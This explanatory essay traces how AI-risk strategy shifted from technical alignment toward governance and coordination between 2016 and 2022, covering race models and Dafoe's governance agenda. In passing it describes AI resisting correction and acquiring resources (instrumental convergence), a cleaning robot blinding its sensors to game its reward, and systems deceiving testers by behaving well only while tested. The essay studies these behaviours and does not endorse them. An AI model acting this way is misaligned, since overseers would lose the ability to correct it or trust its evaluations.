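# Arguments that shifted AI risk strategy from technical solutions toward governance and coordination, 2016–2022

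## The technical plan for AI risk around 2016

Alignment is the technical work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers or users intend. Around 2016, most people who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe expected this work to prevent it. Researchers would find out how to build a safe system, and whoever first built a very powerful one would use their findings. By 2022, many of the same people thought that knowing how to build safe systems would not be enough, because competing developers might skip the safety methods in their haste or see no reason to use them. They put more of their effort into company policy, law, standards and agreements between rivals.

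The AI that worried people working on AI risk did not exist in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, writing that year for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, described AI that could "precipitate a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This is usually called transformative AI. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quoted Karnofsky's phrase but used a broader definition, AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He wanted to include the early stages of a transformation, since most people would not have seen the first steam engines as revolutionary. Arguments about catastrophe mostly concern AI that could cause the largest of these changes.

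### Why the danger looked like a design problem

The fullest statement of the fear about AI was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, about machines that would far exceed people at nearly every mental task. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, laid out its central argument in a review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Bostrom defines intelligence as how well an agent achieves its goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can therefore go with nearly any final goal. An agent as clever as Einstein could in principle have the sole aim of counting the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, getting smarter, and acquiring better technology and more resources.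 A system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and gather resources that people need, even without malice.

The outcome therefore depends on the choice of goal, and choosing one is harder than it looks. Brundage compares a superintelligence to a genie that does what we asked, not what we wished we had asked. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, gave the example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" that puts everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. In Noema's interview *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom said that it is hard to specify what we want in English, let alone in computer code.

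Bostrom thought that a machine able to improve its own design might pass quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, leaving little chance to repair a mistake. People would therefore have to get the starting conditions right, a task he called the control problem. He sorted the possible remedies into those that limit what a system can do, such as confining it or setting tripwires that shut it down, and those that shape its goals. Brundage judged that Bostrom had developed none of the better remedies far enough for anyone to implement them soon. Others doubted that the change would be so fast. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might stall gains in machine intelligence. Katja Grace, another researcher, found little evidence that a technology's rate of progress depends strongly on the money spent on it. A slower rise would leave more room to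 learn from errors and weaken the case for solving everything in advance.

People can think that modern AI has a design problem without accepting a sudden rise. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains, ordinary safety engineering assumes that people wrote the rules a system follows. A machine learning system acquires its rules through training and stores them in numerical weights that people cannot readily interpret. Its developers choose what to reward, then have to find out what rules the system learned.

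Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, approached the matter from this side. The six researchers worked at Google Brain, the AI laboratory OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they thought that talk of superintelligent agents could lead to needless speculation. They wrote instead about accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer had a certain objective in mind and the system that resulted did something harmful and unexpected. Their five problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, fall under three headings according to where the design went wrong:

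- The objective is wrong. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean (a negative side effect), or it switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- The objective is right but too costly to check often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, yet it can ask people what belongs to them only now and then (scalable oversight).
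- The objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or it carries habits from the office into a factory where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The discussion of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a fair idea of what solving such a problem would involve. A designer could penalise a robot for any change to the room from its starting state, but the robot would then resist changes made by other people and even changes that would happen by themselves. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot stood still, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box can cause harm. The designer could instead penalise influence, using an information-theoretic measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. By that measure, however,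 a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit. Each proposal fails in a specific way that suggests the next one, and researchers could test all of them in experiments.

Amodei and colleagues also said that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but set it aside to write about accidents. That was a reasonable division of labour for one paper, but it means their categories trace accidents to faults in the technical design process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases and points out aspects of those cases that such frameworks do not adequately address.

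### The plan and four gaps in it

Bostrom and Amodei and colleagues shared an outlook that implied a plan, though neither stated it explicitly. The technical problem would be solved before anyone built a dangerous system, and then the first builder would have to be made to use the solution. Bostrom comes close to stating this in his closing chapter, where he recommends, among other measures, technical progress on safety and the spread of that progress as good practice among AI researchers. The first builder mattered so much because he took seriously the chance that a single project would get far enough ahead to achieve its goals across the whole world, in which case only that project would need the solution.

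The plan was attractive because it required no treaty or new law, and a small field could start on it at once. It was also attracting money. Brundage mentions a recent $10 million donation by Elon Musk for safety research, of which $1.5 million was to go towards a centre under Bostrom's direction. But even complete technical success leaves four gaps: the builder may not adopt the solution, only some builders may adopt it, it may come too late, and it does not settle who controls the result.

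A developer may know how to build a safe system and still not build it, if doing so takes too much money or time or sacrifices too much performance. What the developer gives up by building the aligned version is called the alignment tax. In the slides for a talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe listed a range of opinions about its size. The most optimistic was that AI won't work at all unless it is safe, so engineers will deal with safety in due course. A middle view was that safety adds between 10% and 1,000% to the dollars, time, talent and compute (computing power and the chips that supply it) that development needs. The most pessimistic was that safety is nearly impossible, like landing on the moon without ever having done a test launch. These were guesses, and the range is too wide to give much guidance. Brundage leaned towards optimism in a comment for *Superintelligence 28*, a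 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought that safety and capability might support each other if AI came to depend on long and frequent contact with people, and that consumers might reward careful companies. Where he is right, developers will build safe systems without further intervention, but the technical plan gave no reason to expect this everywhere.

One careful developer is enough only if no careless one is close behind. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage cites against Bostrom, argued that innovation is spread over many places and that he could see no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. If so, several developers would reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, and each would have to use the alignment method. Bostrom also allowed for this, and described to Noema a slower transition with many systems.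 A careful developer would then face the deployment problem, the question of what to do with a safe and powerful system while less careful developers catch up. Alignment research does not answer that question, because the danger comes from systems that other people are building.

Bostrom noted that researchers had only recently recognised the control problem, and that a later arrival of superintelligence would leave more time to solve it. Dafoe's slides include the view that safety is "not a hard problem if we have two years once we have the system", and almost impossible otherwise. Dafoe considered it an open question whether safety work can run alongside development or must wait for the finished system. If it must wait, a developer six months ahead of its rivals would lose its lead by spending two years on safety. Nobody could be sure that there was much time, either. In a 2016 survey of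 AI experts, the median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would outdo humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two. Dafoe reports these figures but warns that the respondents had no known skill at forecasting.

**Control.** An aligned system does what its developers or users intend, but alignment doesn't determine who those people are or what they want. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that companies and researchers adopt it at first as a voluntary moral commitment. Brundage thought the principle worthy but was unsure how much progress it represented, because calls to build values into technology were old. Bostrom also told Noema that deciding on the values is difficult, because earlier ages had huge moral blind spots and a society that fixed its values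 permanently would fix its blind spots too. Dafoe feared that AI could shift power from the public towards elites and leaders. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper, treats concentrated power as a danger that needs its own preparation. Its proposals include spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

Better research could narrow some of these gaps by making safety methods available sooner and less expensive to adopt. It does little to settle who controls AI systems, though, and may make that question more pressing, since a system that reliably obeys is more useful to anyone who wants to rule with it.

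### AI governance and the older worry about races

The study of these gaps became part of AI governance. In Dafoe's definition, the field "studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", with attention to politics, economics, military affairs, institutions and ethics. In his account, AI safety concerns how people build AI, while governance concerns "the institutions and contexts in which AI is built and used". The term also refers to the norms, institutions and decisions that the field studies, which shape how developers build AI and how others use it.

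In this literature, a race is a competition in which developers gain by finishing first and can speed up by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model of such a race in 2013, a year before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the book, Bostrom argues that collaboration would slow development, leave more room for safety, lower the chance of conflict and spread the gains more fairly. He advises starting to collaborate early, while nobody knows who would win, but admits that a joint international project might need a nearly unattainable level of security.

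The change after 2016 was therefore one of emphasis. Brundage had found Bostrom's strategic chapters lucid but abstract. Bostrom had suggested, for instance, that rival companies could invest in one another, but had not explained how to bring this about in a competitive market. In January 2017 Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, said coordination was something to focus on now, because he wanted to avoid a race "where corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut". The meaning of "safety" also widened. In a 2022 survey of unsolved problems, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues included alignment, monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which people deploy a system.

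| Date | Work or event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman |
| July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues |
| January 2017 | Hassabis's remarks on coordination |
| July 2017 | First draft of Dafoe's research agenda |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter |
| August 2018 | Version 1.0 of Dafoe's agenda |
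| February to November 2019 | OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in stages |
| April 2020 | Report by Brundage and colleagues on verifiable claims |
| October 2022 | United States export controls on advanced chips for China |

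## The race model: how a known safety method can go unused

Developers might know how to build a safe system and still not build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. It considers several teams competing to build the first true AI and calculates how much care each would take if it acted only in its own interest. It first appeared as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites it when discussing how racing could lead to a loss of control over AI.

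### The choice each team faces

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, its skill at building AI, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Precautions therefore lower a team's score, and a team with little skill can compensate by taking fewer of them. How much this helps depends on µ. When µ is 10, dropping every precaution gains a team one point, while skill varies by ten points. When µ is 0.5, a team that drops every precaution beats even the most skilled team that takes full precautions.

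A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Because the teams are alike, they all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. To find s, consider one team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

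- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The gain is εse/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium, the gain from cutting corners equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, even a team at full safety would not benefit from cutting corners, so every team chooses s = 1.

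Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 both start at full safety. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 gains about 0.0067 in expected payoff from better odds of winning and loses 0.005 from the added risk, so it benefits from the cut. The other team has the same incentive. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI may fail. At s = 0.75, the gain and loss from a further small cut are equal, so both teams stop there, with a 25% chance of disaster. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.375.

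The model's important feature for strategy is that any team can choose full safety (s = 1) at any time, so disasters happen only when a team chooses to take less care than it knows how to take. Giving every team a complete safety method would not change the 25% figure as long as using the method made a team lose its place in the race. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects, and making agreements for teams to depart from the equilibrium together.

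### What the teams know about one another

The result changes if each team learns its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium the most capable team always wins, and a team's safety rises with its capability, so weak teams take the biggest risks. The danger comes when every team is weak, because then the winner is weak too.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the risk depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the next best. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second-place team must set its own safety more than Δ lower. Its AI would then succeed with probability at most s − Δ, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is unattractive if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. When Δ is small relative to e, the leader must therefore accept a high risk of failure to stay ahead.

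| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ e |

With µ = 1.5, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

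| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, and halving the enmity lowers it. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. Extra teams lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak winner becomes less likely.

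"Racing to the Precipice" also finds, surprisingly, that the risk of an AI disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. Between two bitter rivals, the risk doubles when each learns its own capability. The paper therefore suggests that teams might sometimes do well to keep what they know secret, though secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

### Cheaper precautions

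Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines µ, and that the best available step was to steer research towards approaches where taking risks brings little return. Their model has no separate term for how much precautions lower a team's score. Suppose the score is c − ks, where k is the number of points a team loses by being fully safe, a simple version of the alignment tax. The original model has k = 1. Dividing every score by k does not change who wins, and it gives c/k − s, which is the original model with capability spread between 0 and µ/k. Technical research that lowers k therefore has the same effect as raising µ.

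Halving how much safety slows a team reduces the risk for two bitter rivals from 25%, 50% and 52% to 0%, 15% and 30%. Five bitter rivals still face risks of 40%, 50% and 54%, so the same change helps less when more teams compete. When teams know nothing, the risk depends only on the ratio µ/(ken), so halving the slowdown reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the enmity or the number of teams. When capabilities are public, halving the slowdown and halving the enmity still have the same effect. The model thus supports both coordination and technical work that makes a safety method quick and inexpensive enough that a hurried team will use it.

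Another kind of technical progress can increase risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that acquire knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker one that it understands better. If researchers make the most powerful version somewhat safer, a state that had been holding back may deploy it, which puts pressure on its rival to take greater risks too. The total risk can then rise, an effect that Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. Beyond some level of safety, further improvements do lower the risk, and that level is lower when the rivals are more hostile.

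The 2013 model behaves the same way. If an AI built with no precautions causes a disaster half the time instead of always, the two bitter rivals who know nothing about their capabilities both abandon precautions altogether, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 50%. They do so because lowering safety by 0.01 now loses a team only 0.0025 in expected payoff and gains it at least 0.0033, at every level of safety. The chance of disaster falls below 25% only if an AI built without precautions fails less than a quarter of the time. In this model, research that reduces how much precautions slow a team down lowers the risk, while research that makes it less dangerous to skip precautions can raise it.

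### One prize, one winner

The model gives a single prize to whoever finishes first. A lower e makes losing less painful, so a runner-up can share in the benefits, but it cannot go on to build its own AI. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, AI development may have no clear end point, and Chinese developers, who have stayed fairly close behind American ones, would probably build a superintelligence soon after any American one. If so, finishing first is worth less and developers have less reason to cut corners. But the model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which leaves out the danger from careless developers who finish soon afterwards.

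Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms deploy too early when the first mover has an advantage. They also found that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, so being first can be a disadvantage.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single contest with many rounds of development. Developers who ignore safety move faster and gain more along the way, but may lose everything in a setback. When the final prize is near and large, careless developers win unless the risk is high. When the prize is far off, the gains from each round matter more and careful developers can take over.

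The effect of regulation depends on how dangerous carelessness is. Suppose careless developers work 1.5 times as fast, the final prize is near, and p is the chance that carelessness ruins them. If everyone is careless, rewards arrive 1.5 times as fast but survive only with probability 1 − p, so the group does better with care once p exceeds 0.33. But a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness keeps spreading until p reaches 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone, where regulation helps. Above 0.78, developers are careful without regulation, and below 0.33, regulation slows a race that benefits the competitors.

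Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average payoff to the competitors. They show that their results hold even when a setback also hurts rival developers, but their measure leaves out people outside the race. If carelessness carried a 30% chance of a catastrophe for everyone, few people outside the race would agree that it should go unregulated. For the risks that concerned Armstrong and colleagues, there is a case for regulation at a much lower p.

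### Speed, caution and unequal rivals

In the 2013 model, more caution always means less speed. If consumers reward reliable products, as Brundage hoped, some precautions will not slow developers down, and developers will take those anyway. The model applies to the other precautions.

Another way to be cautious is to go slower and use the time to learn. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety research. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research spending that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If every company must spend 25% of its compute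 on safety, instead of the 5% Gan otherwise assumes, but all remain free to race, the chance falls only from 75% to 53.6%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

Gan takes the 18-month and 75% figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The results therefore show what would follow if companies were racing that hard, but they are not evidence that companies are doing so.

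Armstrong and colleagues also gave every team the same enmity, which they noted was a simplification. Real rivals may care about different things. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's strategy of long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Even a team with no wish to beat its rivals has a motive to hurry if it thinks one of them is careless, because finishing first would prevent that rival from causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues include this motive in their model.

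In the model, one side can also lag behind. The laggard refrains from using a dangerous technology when enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning, and the race becomes riskier if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to get back into contention, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. Reducing enmity is a more reliable remedy than most of the others, because higher enmity never lowers the risk in the model.

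In recent work, too, more competitors generally mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, some of it moves from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, regulation of resources, and devices that let firms commit to restraint can help in some of the settings the paper examines.

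### Repeated choices and what rivals can see

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, but real companies and states can watch each other for years and respond, which gives restraint a better chance. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in institutions, rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

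When this risk is low, the only equilibrium of the main type studied is a race. When it is high, the firms slow down without government intervention, because each would lose too much in a disaster. In the middle range, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. But where the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research almost keeps pace with full-speed development.

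This result is more hopeful than that of Armstrong and colleagues, but it depends on the firms knowing the risk and responding to it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of stopping after each further round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased the risk of a setback for that player alone if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

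Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so. This resembles the process Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others.

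The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just played safe, being ahead made an unsafe choice less likely, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely. The researchers also examined these patterns only after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed. The 338 participants whose choices they analysed were not running AI companies, and they risked a private setback, which is much less serious than a shared catastrophe.

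Later models also revise the finding that information is dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) shows that states that learn about each other may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and drastically reduce safety. Public information is less risky than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. The race in the 2013 model is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins.

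Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Gan considered full openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. No company can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan adds that real releases fall short of this because companies publish late and keep some research private. The 2013 paper dealt only with openness about how capable a system is, not how to build it.

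Repetition also makes bargains possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Because both sides lose if the pact breaks down, it can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Armstrong and colleagues called their subject an "AI arms race", and many people came to use that phrase about real companies and countries. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They wanted to describe AI development in ways that would foster collaboration.

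The objection makes sense within the model. Suppose talk of a race persuades two teams with an enmity of 0.5 that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. With µ = 1.5 and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 25%, although the technology hasn't changed. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, likewise argued that the idea of an arms race misunderstands the risks of AI and adds new ones.

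People who want less caution have also used the idea of an AI race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. In the model's terms, he was claiming that e is close to 1. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the conclusion that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

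Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accept that race rhetoric reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. Companies would gain from being early even if nobody used the word "race", and people who want to change those incentives have to be able to describe them. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend trust, joint projects and fewer competitors, which is the opposite of Andreessen's advice.

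The objection has more force for rivalries between states than between companies. A government's fear of another country's success depends heavily on its beliefs about that country, which talk can change. A company's revenue from being first depends much less on how people describe the competition. Even among companies, a false report that a rival is being careless could do harm if managers respond to a rival's carelessness as the participants in the 2026 experiment did.

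## Dafoe's 2018 research agenda: alignment as one part of AI governance

Armstrong and colleagues proposed trust, joint projects and agreements as remedies for a race, but left open how rivals could achieve them. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and then Oxford, tried to list the questions this would raise. He finished a first draft of his research agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018. He wrote it for scholars, policymakers and donors who put extreme risks first.

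To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that one big push would give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in hacking, persuasion, military strategy or AI research itself. The laboratory would not know which abilities would come first, how to build the system safely, or how to deploy it so that the world benefited. Alignment research could help it build the system safely, but the laboratory would face all three problems at once.

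Dafoe divided AI governance research into three clusters and compared them to building a city. The technical landscape covers what AI can do and at what cost, just as a city's builders need to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the competing aims of companies, governments and the public, which correspond to the disputes between a city's developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance covers what people would build if they could cooperate, which corresponds to the city's master plan. Dafoe acknowledged this last cluster was the least developed.

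AI safety is one of the agenda's nine numbered sections and the last in the technical landscape cluster. Dafoe describes the main techniques there, such as making a system open to correction by a human overseer. He wants governance researchers to find out how much safety will cost, how late in development the work must happen, and whether outsiders can tell a safe system from an unsafe one, rather than to improve the techniques themselves. The last question matters because agreements between rivals may depend on such checks.

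### Four sources of catastrophe

The agenda describes four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could make a repressive government very hard to remove. Dafoe points out that dictators have historically needed the consent of their soldiers, and that autonomous weapons could end this check on their power.
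- War between great powers. AI could give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, or shift power so suddenly that a state starts a preventive war. It could also make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage.
- Misaligned superhuman systems. Developers could build AI that outdoes people across the board without fully sharing human values, and the result could be extinction or another permanent loss. Racing makes this more likely.
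- Value erosion through competition. Rivals may repeatedly have to choose between what they care about and what keeps them competitive, until they have given up most of what they cared about. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later argued for a related danger.

Alignment research directly addresses only the danger from misaligned systems, and its effect on the other three is mixed. More reliable military systems might make an accidental war less likely, but more reliable surveillance software would help a dictator. Alignment would not prevent value erosion either, because the competitive pressure is on the people giving the orders. Dafoe gave a modest example in a 2022 handbook chapter. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, which made foreign competition a reason to accept less competition at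 home.

Value erosion is the most speculative of the four risks. Critics point out that technology and competition have, over the long run, left people better off. Dafoe replied that the gains since the industrial revolution may have depended on machines making human labour more valuable, and that AI could end this if it replaces workers more than it helps them. Economists still disagree about which effect will dominate, so the objection weakens his case but doesn't refute it.

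### Are the right institutions enough?

Dafoe treated all four risks as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He used "institutions" broadly to include norms and political arrangements, and concluded that having the right ones is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks adequately. Without them, he thought, it might take a "technical miracle" to get through safely. Dafoe thus made institutions the main requirement, whereas in the technical plan of 2016 they mattered mainly as a way to spread a solution that researchers had found.

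The case that the right institutions are necessary rests more on the other three risks than on alignment. If safety turned out to be cheap and easy, developers might solve misalignment without new institutions. The other risks would remain, and nobody has proposed a technical fix for a government that uses obedient machines to oppress people.

It also depends on how badly rivals would behave if nothing restrained them. In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe modelled this with a standard game in which two players keep raising the level of risk until one gives up. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, each player's expected loss is a third of what the prize is worth to it. Suppose a leader thinks that winning the AI race would be as great an improvement on the present as the present is on nuclear war. That leader would then accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. That risk is appalling, but survival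 would still be more likely than not, so the game doesn't support the idea that only a miracle would help. Dafoe expected real leaders to do worse than the players in the game, because they might be overconfident, misunderstand the contest, or feel that their honour was at stake.

The claim that institutions would be sufficient is harder to defend. Institutions can supply money and time and forbid a developer to deploy a system, but they cannot make an alignment method exist. They are enough only if they can obtain a technical solution when they need one. Dafoe had some reason to think they could. In a 2017 talk, he called it plausible that alignment mainly needs time, because developers could test a finished system much as companies test a drug before selling it. In the agenda, he also suggested that a high degree of caution before deployment may be close to necessary and sufficient for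 safety. If both ideas are right, institutions only have to make developers cautious.

But the agenda also contains the main objection to this argument, which is that tests may not be enough. Dafoe lists this possibility among the lessons of earlier safety research, because a system may be too complex for its overseers to understand or clever enough to deceive them. Drug trials don't face the risk of deception, since a drug cannot detect that it is being tested and behave better until the trial ends. If tests of AI systems fail in this way, waiting would help only if researchers used the time to find better methods, and institutions would have to keep dangerous systems out of use until they did.

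How long an institution could do that depends on its powers. Dafoe sketches four possible international bodies. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also check whether states complied and authorise sanctions against those that did not. A third would enforce the rules itself. The strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as the proposed Atomic Development Authority would have done for nuclear materials. A standards body might be enough if alignment took only a few months of testing, but if it took decades, the world would probably need something close to the monopoly.

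The word "right" also makes the claim look stronger than it is. If the right institutions are the ones that remove the risks, they are sufficient by definition, and the question is whether anyone can build them. Dafoe was cautious about this. He thought AI was less suited to international agreements than other fields in four respects: compliance is hard to define, compliance is hard to check, cheating is tempting, and being cheated is dangerous. Two things favored agreement. Rivals might come to see the stakes as existential, and relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. By 2022 he was describing how China and the West were separating their supply chains and research, and he called building strong global institutions for AI a "historically unparalleled challenge". He also warned that a world authority could itself become totalitarian,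 so the remedy for one of his four risks could cause another.

The claim is therefore too strong for alignment. Institutions seem necessary to prevent most of what Dafoe feared, but they are enough to prevent misaligned AI only if technical research also succeeds, so they should fund and protect that research.

### The safety production function

How strong the institutions must be depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Economists use a production function to describe how much output a firm gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Dafoe proposed a safety production function, which would describe how much safety developers get from compute, money, talent and time for evaluation. He also included limits on what a system can do once deployed, and norms that encourage people to report risks. Nobody knew the shape of this function, so he described a range of views about the cost of preventing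 a catastrophe:

| View | Cost of safety compared with development | What it implies for governance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% | Modest rules are probably enough |
| Medium, incentives are right | 10–100% | Companies pay for safety because disasters would hurt them |
| Medium, incentives will become right | 10–100% | Customers, courts and regulators correct companies after early accidents |
| Medium, people muddle through | 10–100% | Imperfect rules keep the risk tolerable, as with nuclear energy |
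| Medium, strong pressure against safety | 10–100% | Rules must force impatient developers to wait |
| Hard | Over 100% | Every capable developer may have to hold back, perhaps for years |

Suppose a system takes 20 months to build and the closest rival is four months behind. In the easy case, safety work adds between six days and two months, so the leader can finish it before the rival catches up. In the medium case it adds between two and 20 months, so a four-month lead is enough only near the bottom of that range. In the hard case it adds more than 20 months, and the leader will have enough time only if the rival also waits.

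Besides the performance lost to safety, Dafoe considered how much a developer gains from being slightly better than its rivals. If safety makes a translation program 10% slower, few customers will notice, but the same slowdown could decide the outcome of a cyberattack. Even a small performance loss can therefore require strong governance where small advantages are decisive, while a large loss may require less elsewhere.

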